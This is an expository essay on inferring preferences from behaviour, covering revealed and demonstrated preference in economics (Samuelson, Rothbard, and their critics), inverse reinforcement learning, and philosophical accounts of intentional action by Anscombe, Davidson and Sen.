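# Inferring preferences from behaviour: what a theory of choice must assume about motivated action

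## Preferences, choices and rewards: the basic ideas

Inferring a preference from behaviour means working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. Economists do this to predict how shoppers will respond to a change in price. Philosophers ask when the inference is sound, and machine-learning researchers write programs that infer preferences from records of human behaviour.

Suppose a man spends a free hour at a concert when he could have gone to a film. The economist Murray Rothbard (1956) used this example in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* and concluded only that the man ranked the concert above the film when he chose. One evening does not establish that he is fond of music or that he will choose the same way next week. Even the narrow conclusion needs support, because he may have thought the cinema was shut, or may have stepped into the concert hall to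 get out of the rain.

### Preference and utility

A preference is an agent's comparative ranking of at least two options. A man may want to go to a concert and also want to see a film. These are two desires, and he has a preference only once he ranks one option above the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that preferences are subjective, so the ranking is the man's own and does not imply that concerts are better than films. His preference scale is his ranking of all the options, such as the concert first, the film second and an evening at home third.

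Deciding what to rank takes some care. Economists usually rank bundles of goods, while most philosophers rank states of affairs. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. She cares about the result she can get from the goods, which a list of goods leaves out.

Theorists usually assume that a preference scale is complete, meaning that of any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. A diner who can compare every pair of dishes on a menu has complete preferences over that menu. Many people manage well with incomplete preferences. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Some gaps in a person's preferences close when she learns more or thinks harder. Others could close in several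 ways, and her present preferences don't determine which. Some may never close, such as whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. These gaps can be hard for an observer to detect, because a person who has to choose will pick something, and her choice can look the same whether or not she had ranked the options.

The other property is transitivity. If the man prefers the concert to the film, and the film to staying at home, then he prefers the concert to staying at home. Economists in particular tend to treat this as a requirement of rationality, and the best-known argument for it is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay ten cents for any exchange that gets her a stamp she prefers. She takes A to a dealer and trades A and ten cents for C, then C and ten cents for B, then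 B and ten cents for A. She has her original stamp back but is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

The money-pump argument assumes both that the collector's preferences are cyclic and that she will always pay something for the next trade, however many she has already made. If she gets fed up after the third trade and refuses to pay any more, she stops losing money, even though her preferences among the stamps are still cyclic.

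In another defence of transitivity, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that attributing preferences makes no sense unless "preferred to" is transitive, just as measuring length makes no sense unless "longer than" is transitive. On this view, an observer who seems to see a cycle in someone's preferences should first suspect that he has misread the choices.

Still, it is easy to describe preferences that break the rule. Suppose a drinker is offered a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he may well be indifferent between them, yet he clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Strict preferences can also form a cycle if a different feature decides each comparison. A buyer of Christmas ornaments might prefer box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to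 box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number and options between which the agent is indifferent get equal numbers. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent those preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. If preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, a utility function always exists, because each option can be assigned the number of options it is at least as good as.

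Utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers matters. The concert, the film and the evening at home could get 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 2 and 1. With cardinal utility, the sizes of the gaps matter too, as on a thermometer, where the step from 41°C to 43°C equals the step from 27°C to 29°C. Cardinal utilities of 10, 9 and 1 would mean that the film comes close to the concert and that staying at home is far behind both.

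### From pleasure to preference to choice

The economists who founded the modern theory of consumer choice in the 1870s treated utility as an amount of pleasure. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007) summarises this standard history before challenging parts of it. On the standard account, if one bundle of goods gave a consumer 20 units of utility and another gave 25, the difference was a quantity of feeling. Francis Edgeworth, a British economist of that period, hoped for a "hedonimeter" that would measure this feeling, but he had no such instrument, and the theory rested on introspection. By the early twentieth century scientists had largely stopped counting introspection as observation, and economists began to look for a foundation that did not depend on it.

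The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto replaced measurable utility with a scale of preferences. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, explained why this was more than a change of vocabulary. A utility function determines which of any two sets of goods the consumer prefers, so it determines a preference scale. But many different functions fit the same scale, because doubling all the numbers, or squaring them if they are positive, leaves the scale unchanged. Five successive positions could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and nothing the consumer does could be evidence for one series over the other.

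That holds for choices among outcomes that are certain. Choices among gambles give more information, as Frank Ramsey argued in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944. Suppose the man is indifferent between the film for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of the concert and a one-quarter chance of an evening at home. If home is set at 0 and the concert at 1, the film is at 0.75. Provided that he values a gamble by weighting each outcome by its probability, the gaps between the numbers now measure his willingness to take risks for one outcome over another, though not his pleasure.

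Hicks and Allen then had to rebuild the theory of demand without amounts of utility. They replaced the extra pleasure from one more unit of a good with the quantity of another good that would just make up for losing a unit of the first. Suppose a shopper would need two apples to make up for a lost pear. If a pear costs the same as one apple, she gains by trading apples for pears, and she keeps trading until the rate at which she is willing to exchange them matches the ratio of their prices. An economist can therefore infer something about her ranking from prices and purchases, as long as she is trying to get what she prefers, which the new theory still assumed.

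In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from choices and dropping "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". His theory needed one restriction on what people choose, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, someone who picks one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another does not pick the second when they can afford the first.

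Consider a shopper who buys only bread and cheese, in one of two batches:

| | Batch one: 6 loaves, 2 cheeses | Batch two: 2 loaves, 4 cheeses |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: loaf $1, cheese $1 | $8 (she buys this) | $6 |
| Week 2: loaf $1, cheese $3 | $12 | $14 (she buys this) |

Each week she could have afforded the batch she didn't buy, so her two purchases break the axiom. If bread had instead risen to $3 in the second week while cheese stayed at $1, batch one would have cost $20 and batch two $10. With only $10 to spend, she could not have afforded batch one, so buying batch two would not have broken the axiom. An economist needs only prices and purchases to apply the test, but must also assume that the shopper's tastes did not change between the two weeks to interpret a violation as inconsistency.

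Samuelson derived most of the standard theory of demand from the weak axiom. But the axiom compares only two batches at a time, so it can allow cycles of preference among three or more. Economists later added a stronger axiom to rule out such cycles too.

Scholars disagree about how radical Samuelson meant to be. In *Preferences*, the philosopher Guala points out that Samuelson did not use the phrase "revealed preference" in his 1938 article, introducing it only in 1948, and that some historians deny he was ever a committed behaviourist. The word "revealed" does suggest that there is something behind a choice for it to reveal. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, however, Samuelson drew a comparison with physics. Physicists find it useful for prediction to describe Galileo's ball as rolling down an inclined plane "as if to minimize" a certain mathematical quantity, but nobody thinks the ball wants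 anything. A utility function might fit a shopper's purchases just as well, but the fit alone would not show that she has wants, so the observer needs another reason to think she does.

### Policies, rewards and learning from behaviour

Machine-learning researchers describe behaviour in terms of policies and reward functions instead. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. "Take the bus if it rains, otherwise walk" is a policy for getting to work. A reward function assigns numbers to situations and actions to represent an agent's goals. In chess, the rewards are usually 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The total reward over each possible course of events ranks those courses, much as a utility function ranks options.

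In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the program finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns a high total reward over time. Because the total matters more than the reward at any single step, giving up a queen in chess can be the right move if it leads to a win, even though the sacrifice itself earns nothing.

This works when somebody can write down the reward function, but often nobody can. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrow examples from earlier work of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. People do these things easily, yet it is unclear what numbers would capture doing them well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from a record of what people did and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

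Imitation learning is a simpler method, in which a program learns which action people take in each situation. Its advantage is that the programmer need not assume that the actions were good or even had a purpose. Copying may be enough when new situations resemble the recorded ones, but it can fail when they differ. For example, a robot might watch people carry plates from a table to a sink, always walking around a chair. If someone then removes the chair, a robot that has only copied the path may still take the detour, whereas one that has inferred the people's goal can go straight to the sink.

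The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate what travellers care about in a route, including traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The estimated reward function had 360 million parameters, and the recommendations based on it reportedly improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Economists have a similar reason to infer wants. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past sales offer almost no evidence of what Danes would do under a low one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would behave under other tax rates. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon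 dioxide emissions. These predictions concern a policy Denmark has not yet tried, and they are only as reliable as the estimated preferences.

Unlike copying, both methods also assume that people act so as to get much of what they want, apart from some random variation. Quite different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. This is a worse problem than the freedom to renumber a scale, because two numberings of the same scale at least agree about what the person prefers.

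### Two opposite errors

Rothbard named two mistakes economists can make about preferences, "psychologizing" and "behaviorism". Psychologizing is treating preference scales as if they existed separately from action. Behaviorism is treating what an agent does as movement without motive, so that preference either disappears from the account or becomes a name for a pattern of behaviour.

The psychologiser assumes too much about the man who went to the concert. He supposes that the man had a complete ranking of entertainments before he chose and will still have it afterwards, and that enough questions or observations would reveal it. The behaviouriser leaves out too much, recording only that a body moved from the street to a seat and may do so again with a certain probability.

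The obvious way to correct either error leads towards the other. An economist who distrusts hidden scales may record only the man's movements, but then he has no reason to call the evening a choice. If he brings the motive back to explain the evening, he can easily credit the man with a whole ranking that none of his actions has shown. Machine-learning researchers can make the same errors. Imitation learning can work without any reference to wants, while an IRL program produces a definite table or formula of rewards, which is easy to mistake for something stored in the person all along.

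## Rothbard's two errors and demonstrated preference

Rothbard's account of the two errors was part of his attempt, following the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, to derive economic theory by logic from the fact that people act. He argued that stones and planets only move, whereas a person uses means, such as time, money or labour, to reach an end. An hour or a dollar used for one end can't be used for another, so acting involves choosing, and a person who chooses must rank what he takes above what he gives up. Someone who spends five dollars on a shirt ranked the shirt above any other use he could have found for the money. Rothbard used the term "demonstrated preference" for a preference that an observer can deduce from a choice in this way.

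The deduction does not require an observer to know what else the buyer could have done with the five dollars. As Megger (2024) points out in *Demonstrated preference in the Austrian economic analysis*, Rothbard assumes only that there was some second-best use. Nor does the purchase show why the buyer wanted the shirt. Rothbard leaves that to psychology, which studies how people come to value things, and has economics start from the fact that they have ends. For example, the law of diminishing marginal utility holds that each further unit of a good is worth less to its owner than the one before. A psychologist might explain this by satiety, since a fifth egg pleases less than the first, but Rothbard's explanation is that the owner uses the first eggs for the purpose he values most and later eggs for purposes he values less, regardless of how he feels while eating them.

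Rothbard used "psychologizing" for the error of treating preference scales as if they existed apart from action. Megger finds two objections under this name, one to speculating about preferences that no action has shown and the other to economists asking why people have the preferences they do. An economist can speculate that the man at the concert would have ranked the film above an evening at home without having a theory of how the man came by his tastes. Only the objection to speculation limits what an observer may infer, and Rothbard applied it strictly. When the economist Vivian Walsh wanted economics to use statements such as "he is a smoker" rather than "he is smoking now", Rothbard assigned them to history and psychology instead.

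Behaviourism makes the opposite error and leaves out the motive. *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations* (Caplan, 1999) quotes Rothbard recalling an example Mises used in class. A behaviourist watching Grand Central Station would record people hurrying back and forth at certain times of day. An observer who assumes they have purposes can work out that they are going to work in the morning and home at night. Rothbard thought the British economist Ian Little was the leading behaviourist of the day. Little was pleased that the maximizing individual "at last disappears" from his analysis, and Rothbard replied that economics disappears as well.

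Rothbard accused Pareto of both errors. On his account, Pareto dismissed demonstrated preference as a tautology, tried to remove subjective preferences from economics, and also tried to measure preference scales apart from anything people do. Rothbard traced the last two aims, which look incompatible, to a wish to give every concept "operational meaning", so that some test could prove a statement using it false. One person could make both mistakes because an economist with that wish may look for tests in outward behaviour or in the workings of the mind. Rothbard cites only one essay of Pareto's and does not go through its argument, so his charge is weak evidence about Pareto.

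In a passage of *Human Action* that Megger quotes, Mises had argued more bluntly that scales of value have "no independent existence" apart from what people actually do. In his view, observers learn about these scales only by watching actions, and every action agrees perfectly with the scale because the scale is only an instrument for interpreting the action. Taken literally, this means that the concert-goer's ranking is the economist's way of describing what he did, and not something inside him that led him to go to the hall.

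If the scale is only a tool of interpretation, it can't have moved the man to do anything. That is hard to reconcile with Rothbard's case against behaviourism, since he insists that desires do move people. His wording also differs from Mises's. He wrote that an action "reveals part of a man's preference scale at that time", which implies that the scale has other parts that the action does not reveal.

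### Samuelson as psychologiser and as behaviourist

Rothbard's main example of psychologizing is Samuelson's theory of revealed preference. This is surprising, because later writers usually associate the theory with behaviourism, the other error. Econlib's *just resting* (2005) calls inferring utility from observed choices a form of behaviourism, with the motto "watch what people do, not what they say". Pham (2017), in *Mainstream Economics and the Austrian School*, also traces revealed preference to behaviourism, because the theory does not appeal to mental states or psychological dispositions.

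Samuelson's evidence consists only of choices, and Rothbard credits him for refusing to use questionnaires. But Rothbard objects to the next step, in which the economist combines many purchases made at different times to map a single preference scale. That step assumes that the shopper had a scale all along and that it stayed the same, and Rothbard sees no reason to believe either.

Whether Rothbard's label fits depends on what the scale is supposed to be. If it is only a compact description of the shopper's purchases, like the quantity that Galileo's ball behaves "as if" it were minimizing, the label doesn't fit, because nobody has claimed that a scale exists. The charge of behaviourism does succeed, because the description contains no motives. If the scale is something she has and acts on, Rothbard's label fits and the charge of behaviourism fails. An economist who calls the scale a mere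 summary when asked for evidence of it, but treats it as a fact about the shopper when giving advice about her welfare, makes both mistakes, much as Rothbard said Pareto did.

### The charge of tautology

In 1934 the economist Alan Sweezy attacked the idea behind demonstrated preference, before it had a name. He objected to a sentence by the American economist Irving Fisher, "Each individual acts as he desires." Sweezy argued that unless psychologists can test this sentence, it reduces to "each individual acts as he acts", because we can only find out what somebody desires by looking at what he does.

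Rothbard replied that Sweezy was applying the standards of physics where they don't belong. Physicists have to propose laws and test them because they don't know the causes of what they observe. Economists already know that people act for ends, because having an end distinguishes an action from the motion of a stone. They can therefore be certain that some desire motivates every action, and learn which desire it was from the particular action.

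This answers the objection as Sweezy put it. Falling stones and sneezing people move as they move, but not as they desire. Fisher's sentence is false of them, while Sweezy's version is true, so the two can't mean the same. Mises Daily's *Choice and Preference* supports Rothbard with a remark by the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, that nobody could choose an alternative unless it seemed in some way more attractive than the others. On that view, preferring an alternative is part of choosing it.

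But Rothbard can be certain that actions are motivated only because he defines them that way. The definition doesn't help an observer decide whether a given piece of behaviour was an action. According to an essay in Mises Wire, the Mises Institute's online magazine, the American philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection. He noted that not all behaviour is purposive, and that the psychologist B. F. Skinner had a rival theory, operant conditioning, which explains behaviour by the consequences that followed similar behaviour in the past. Whether Skinner's theory is true of people is an empirical question. If it explained what shoppers do better than ends and means did, Rothbard couldn't defend his account by saying that all actions have motives.

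Explanations of particular acts can also remain circular. Suppose we say that a man went to the concert because he preferred it to the film, but know that he preferred it only because he went. The general truth that actions have motives does not break this circle. Other evidence could, such as his having turned down a free cinema ticket that morning or told a friend that he was longing to hear the orchestra. The claim that he preferred the concert would then rest on more than his being there, and it could turn out to be wrong. Rothbard cannot use most of this evidence, because he distrusts what people say about their preferences and refuses to combine choices made at different times. He might not mind, since he wanted to deduce preferences from actions, not to predict actions from preferences. Still, his reply rescues Fisher's sentence without showing that any particular preference explains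 any particular act.

### Rankings among the options not taken

Rothbard's rule that economics should use only demonstrated preferences can mean either that we can know nothing about preferences that no action has shown, or that such preferences do not exist. Kvasnička (2008) drew this distinction in *Rothbard's Welfare Theory* and thought that Rothbard may have meant the first but wrote as if he believed the second. For example, Rothbard argued that because no action can show indifference, a person who chooses is never indifferent.

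Megger turned the two readings into a strong and a weak thesis. The strong thesis is that people have only the preferences they demonstrate in action. The weak thesis is that they may have others, but economic theories can be based only on demonstrated preferences.

Nozick had already found a difficulty for the strong thesis in the idea of cost. Economists usually take the cost of an act to be the value of the best alternative given up. Austrians accept this too, and Posvanc (2024) describes their version as the value an agent ascribes to the closest alternative he forgoes. The American economist James Buchanan (1969) argued in *Cost and Choice* that this value must always be speculative, because once a person has chosen, he can no longer find out what the alternative would have been worth.

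Suppose the man went to the concert when he could also have gone to the film or stayed at home. The cost of the concert is the value of the film or of the evening at home, whichever he ranked higher. His choice shows that he ranked the concert above both, but not how he ranked the film against staying at home, because he took neither. Nozick concluded in *On Austrian methodology* (1977), in a passage that Megger quotes, that if preference makes no sense apart from an actual choice, then the cost of the chosen act makes no sense either. The problem arises whenever someone rejects more than one option, as people nearly always do.

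According to another Mises Wire essay, which answers a different objection from Nozick, Mises held that a preference scale exists only at the moment of choice. A defender of Mises could therefore say that the man had a full ranking of concert, film and home at that moment and lost it immediately afterwards. This would preserve both the idea of cost and Rothbard's point that scales need not last. But it would give up the strong thesis, because the lower part of the ranking would have existed, if only for a moment, without the choice showing it.

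Rothbard relies on such rankings himself. In the section *III. Utility Theory*, he sets out a man's value scale for eggs, with nine ranks running from five eggs at the top to the fifth egg at the bottom. No single act could demonstrate all nine. He also imagines a collector who would give $10,000 for a Rembrandt and $8,000 for a Holbein but no more than $20 for a Munnings, and says that we may observe these ranks. But Rothbard describes only what the collector would be willing to pay, and an actual purchase at one price would show only one comparison. If the collector bought all three paintings on different days, Rothbard could combine the purchases into a single scale only by assuming that the collector's tastes had not changed, an assumption he rejects when Samuelson makes it.

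### Introspection and the technical meaning of "preference"

The American economist Bryan Caplan argued against the strong thesis by appealing to introspection. In his example, he wants ice cream now, but by the time he finds a vendor ten minutes later, buying it will show only what he prefers at that later moment. His actions will also never reveal what he would have bought at prices other than the market price. Yet he knows both by introspection. Caplan models his argument on Rothbard's own case against the behaviourists, which holds that an action involves more than the behaviour an onlooker can see. Caplan adds that "there is more to my preferences than my action".

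Caplan's desire for ice cream becomes a preference once he ranks having some now above going without. People make such comparisons all the time without acting on them, so the example counts against the claim that no such rankings exist. It is less useful to an observer, who can't look into Caplan's mind and has to rely on what he does or says.

Walter Block, an economist who defends Rothbard, answered Caplan in *Austrian Theorizing* (1999). In the passages Megger quotes, Block said that wishes such as getting ice cream without money, or buying it later, are not preferences "in the technical sense", meaning the rankings of ends on which people base their actions. He compared this to physicists' use of "work", which differs from the everyday meaning. He also asked how economists could know that preferences in the non-technical sense exist.

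Caplan (2001), in *Probability, Common Sense, and Realism*, responded that if people do have preferences they don't act on, as is ordinarily believed, economists risk error by ignoring them, whatever they call them. And if Austrians are only using the word "preference" differently, many of their old disputes with other economists may be verbal too. Most economists use "indifferent" in the ordinary sense when they say that someone can be indifferent between two sweaters, so Rothbard could not show that they had committed a fallacy by redefining the word.

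Block can define "preference" as he likes, but he can't use his definition to settle a question about what people want. In physics, someone who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, but his arms still get tired. An economist can likewise reserve the word "preference" for rankings that lead to action, and he will still need another word for the ranking of the film above the evening at home.

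Megger rejects the strong thesis because it conflicts with common sense and because Austrian economists need undemonstrated preferences in their own theories. It would also rule out a whole class of mental states, including memories, that people have even when they are not aware of them. Megger offers a milder reading of Mises, in which "scales" means fixed and perfectly ordered rankings of the sort that rational choice theorists assume. He doubts that anyone has such rankings, since people change their minds and can hold conflicting preferences without noticing. Someone might prefer socialism to capitalism and productive uses of resources to waste, without seeing that, as Megger believes, the two preferences exclude each other. On this reading, Mises could deny that such scales exist and still accept that people have preferences they haven't acted on.

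### Losses that nobody chose

The weak thesis is harder to refute because it makes no claim about what exists. Its effects are easiest to see when something happens to a person who has no choice about it. A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber demonstrates that he would rather keep his life than his money, but not that he would rather not have met the robber, because nobody offered him that choice.

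Kvasnička argues that a man who fails to resist a robber may not be bold enough, so his passivity does not prove that he enjoys being robbed. Resisting would not prove that he minds, either, because he might like fighting and have gone to a dangerous place to find a fight. Similarly, somebody who accepts an ugly present from a friend has shown that she prefers accepting it to hurting his feelings. She may still wish that he had never bought it, but nothing she could do with the present would demonstrate this, because refusing a gift is different from never having been offered one. In each case, the choice shows how the person ranks the options available in that situation, but not how they rank the situation itself against others they might have been in.

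Rothbard needed to exclude preferences of this second kind for his theory of welfare. In *V. Welfare Economics*, he adopts a rule associated with Pareto, under which a change increases "social utility" only if somebody gains and nobody loses, in their own judgement. Two people who trade voluntarily both expect to gain. But if an envious neighbour hates to see them prosper, he loses, and under Pareto's rule nobody could say that the trade increased social utility. Rothbard replies that the neighbour's preferences about other people's trades are irrelevant because he has not demonstrated them in action, and that if he announces his envy, he might be joking, playing a literary game or lying. Rothbard concludes that the free market always increases social utility.

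Rothbard also concludes that no act of government can increase social utility. If the government forbids two people to trade, he says, both lose, because they would otherwise have made the exchange. But no action has demonstrated their preference for trading, at least if they obeyed the ban without protest. Kvasnička argues that Rothbard's two conclusions therefore can't both hold. If undemonstrated losses count, the envious neighbour's loss can undermine the first conclusion. If they don't count, the people whom the government coerces have no losses to set against the officials' gains, and the second conclusion fails. Even a murder would then increase social utility, since the murderer's act shows that he expects to gain and the victim can't demonstrate a loss.

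Rothbard's treatment of cartels illustrates the switch. When producers agree to raise their prices, he disregards the objection that many consumers are worse off, arguing that no observer can compare people's utilities from one period to the next. When the government breaks up the cartel, he says this "demonstrably injures the producers". Yet the producers did not choose the prohibition any more than the consumers chose the higher prices.

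Jeffrey Herbener, who replied to Kvasnička in the same journal issue, held that economists combine what they see with what they know about action in general. When a farmer plants corn, an economist can deduce, though not observe, that he prefers corn to the next best crop he considered. Herbener thinks economists can deduce losses from coercion in a similar way. If a threat was necessary to stop two people from trading, it is reasonable to infer that they wanted to trade. But this infers a preference they have not acted on from their circumstances. An economist who allows such inferences about forbidden trades can reject a claim of envy only because the evidence for it is poor, and sometimes the evidence will be good.

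In 2019, Igor Wysocki, with Block and a third author, defended Rothbard against Kvasnička. Wysocki (2021) then disowned that defence and came to appreciate Kvasnička's criticism. Fegley and Israel, in *A defense of Austrian welfare economics*, maintain that later critics, including Wysocki, have misunderstood demonstrated preference and that Rothbard's reconstruction remains intact.

The philosopher David Gordon offers a more modest defence in the Mises Institute's *Misunderstanding Demonstrated Preference*. A correspondent had described a prude who is unhappy that other people look at pornography and would most like a free market with a ban on it. Nothing he does in a free market can show that preference. Gordon answers that demonstrated preference concerns only the choices someone faces at a particular time, not his ranking of possible states of affairs, and that it is not a claim about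 the meaning of "preference". This position is coherent and avoids the strong thesis. But whether people are better off under a free market is a question about states of affairs. Gordon's version leaves out the prude's unhappiness, so an economist who adopts it can't conclude that nobody has lost.

### Whether demonstrated preferences are certain

Rothbard and Block's main reason for the weak thesis is that only demonstrated preferences are known with certainty. Megger denies that an observer has this certainty. He describes a baptism as seen by someone who knows nothing of Christianity. The stranger would see a man pour water on a child's head and make a sign on its forehead, but he could watch carefully without learning that the parents wanted to cleanse the child of original sin and bring it into the Church. To infer the aim from the movements, he would have to learn what the people believed.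 Any conclusion about their preferences would be an interpretation and could be wrong.

When an economist makes up an example to explain a theory, he can be certain what the person in it prefers because he stipulates it. But as Megger points out, he can just as easily stipulate preferences that the person never acts on. He can't be certain of either kind of preference in real people.

The two kinds differ in degree. Megger accepts that an observer usually has much better grounds for attributing a preference to someone who has acted on it than to someone who has never pursued its object. Caplan notes that if a person says he envies the rich, nobody can prove that he means it, but an observer can still ask how likely he is to be telling the truth. Block had argued that we know what it means when somebody signs a contract but not when somebody appears envious. Caplan agrees that envy may be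 harder to recognise, but he sees no difference in kind, because both judgements depend on understanding another person and both can be mistaken.

Megger therefore considers the weak thesis more sensible than the strong one, and probably what Rothbard intended, but thinks nobody has justified it well enough. He adds that in practice it leads to much the same results as the strong thesis. Suppose that everyone in a village would rather breathe clean air and would pay a little more for cleaner heating. Each villager burns rubbish anyway, because he is convinced that the others will keep burning theirs and that persuading them wouldn't be worth the effort. An economist who may use only demonstrated preferences has to conclude that the villagers don't value clean air enough to pursue it. He misses the possibility that they would all prefer an outcome they can't bring about individually.

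Megger thinks the only version of the doctrine free of serious objections is the causal claim that preferences affect prices and other social processes only when people act on them. He accepts this claim but denies that it is enough to support Rothbard's conclusions about welfare, monopoly or public goods. It is also of limited help in predicting what a person will do next. On the night of the concert, it made no difference to anybody whether the man ranked the film above an evening at home, but he would have acted on that ranking if the concert had sold out.

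## What makes a movement a choice

Rothbard and his critics disagree about how much the man's choice of the concert shows about his preferences, but they all assume that he chose the concert. If he went in only to get out of the rain, he chose to sit somewhere dry instead of staying outside.

Watching a person's movements more closely won't settle what he meant to do. An actor could pour water on a child's head exactly as the priest does in Megger's example of a baptism, but only to finish a scene. Caplan raises a similar doubt about contracts. Economists assume that two people who sign a contract prefer its terms to having no deal, but each may only have wanted to write his name on the paper, as a joke or to improve his handwriting.

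Caplan was answering Rothbard's refusal to accept announcements of envy as evidence. If an announcement doesn't count because it might be a joke, a signature on a contract doesn't count either, and signing would never demonstrate a preference for the contract's terms. In practice, people who watch a couple visit a house, haggle over the price and hire a removal van know that the couple aren't just practising their signatures when they sign. The pen would move the same way in either case, so observers know this from what surrounds the signing.

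Very different movements can also amount to the same action. In *Two Notes on Preference and Indifference*, the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe quotes the philosopher John Searle's observation that one set of bodily movements might be a dance, a signal or a way of testing one's muscles, and that people can perform one type of action with a vast number of different movements. One person can buy a house by signing a form, another by clicking a button and a third by nodding to an auctioneer. An observer who sorted behaviour by movement alone would group the nod with other nods and miss that all three people had bought a house.

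### One action under several descriptions

The main example in *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, is a man pumping water into the tank of a house. He knows that someone else has poisoned the source. He is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, refilling the tank and poisoning the people who live in the house. Anscombe held that these are four descriptions of one action. Other descriptions are also true of it, such as that he is making the pump click and casting a moving shadow on some rocks.

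An action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Anscombe's test is to ask the person "Why?", in the sense that calls for a reason. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the answers form a chain. A man is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is replenishing the house's supply. Each answer redescribes the same action in terms of a further aim. If someone asks why he is making that clicking noise and he says he hadn't noticed it, he isn't making it intentionally.

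Ignorance can also make an action intentional under one description but not another. Oedipus struck a man intentionally, and the man was his father, but Oedipus didn't intentionally strike his father. In an example from the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. We can't infer from this action that he would rather ruin Smith's wood than his own, because he didn't act intentionally under the description "sawing Smith's plank".

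But suppose the man at the pump says of the poison, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." Anscombe noted that this answer falls outside the range she had used to define intentional action. The man doesn't give the poisoning as his aim, but he can't claim he didn't know about it. She thought it absurd that he could settle what he intended by making a little speech to himself. He may be telling the truth if he pumps every day and does nothing beyond his usual work, but few people would believe him if he came in on his day off to do it.

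Suppose a man pumps poisoned water into a house and says he is only doing his job. Even if he is telling the truth, an observer can learn something about his preferences. He knows that the people in the house will die and he could stop, so he ranks pumping with their deaths above not pumping, though he need not want them dead. His options include consequences that he foresees but does not intend, so his preference can't be inferred from his aim alone, which could be the same as that of any other man doing his job.

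### Acting because of a reason

According to the University of Notre Dame's *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson held that a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. In his example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a burglar outside. The man wanted light and believed that flipping the switch would provide it, but he had no such attitude or belief about warning burglars. He therefore turned on the light intentionally but did not intentionally warn anyone.

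Having a reason that fits an action is different from acting for that reason. The man at the concert may love the orchestra and know that it is playing tonight, yet go in only because of the rain. His love of the orchestra was a good reason to go in, but it doesn't explain why he did, since he didn't go in because of it. Davidson argued in 1963 that this "because" is causal. As Lepore and Ludwig put it, the agent's reasons both bring the action about and justify it, at least minimally and from his own point of view.

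Davidson later described a case in which even this was not enough, in his 1973 essay *Freedom to Act*. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief matched what happened and caused it, but he never chose to let go. An observer who knew everything about his wishes and saw the rope slip could easily conclude that he preferred his own safety to the other man's life.

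The desire has to cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way was. An observer can still look for signs of it. Someone who has decided to drop a rope will shake it loose if it catches on his glove, while someone whose grip has failed will probably grab at it. The difference is whether he adjusts what he does to make the rope fall. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a horrified man may freeze, but it goes beyond finding a desire that fits the movement.

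The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long debate over whether reasons are causes. Some philosophers hold instead that we explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to him. They still have to distinguish the music lover who went in to hear the orchestra from the one who went in to escape the rain, because either reason would make going in intelligible. So on either view, an observer needs to know which of his reasons the man acted on.

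### Which options a choice is between

If actions have several descriptions, so do the options people choose between, and a list of physical objects can't serve as a list of options. Wysocki (2021), in *The problem of indifference and homogeneity in Austrian economics*, takes an example from the economist Mateusz Machaj, in which a woman has a ring from her fiancé and a stranger in the street gives her a physically identical one. She would be unlikely to swap one for the other. Conversely, someone who believes apple juice and mineral water serve all his purposes equally well may treat them as the same good.

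The Indian economist Amartya Sen showed how important this is in his 1993 article *Internal Consistency of Choice*. A guest at dinner sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but she takes nothing because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

Listed as objects, her options are apple A or nothing from the basket with one apple, and apple A, apple B or nothing from the basket with two. She takes nothing from the first basket and A from the second. This breaks the condition Sen labelled property alpha, under which an option picked from a larger set must also be picked from any smaller set that contains it. Her choices also break Samuelson's weak axiom, because she takes nothing when she could have A, and A when she could have nothing. No single ranking of A, B and nothing could produce both choices unless she were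 indifferent between A and nothing, and she isn't.

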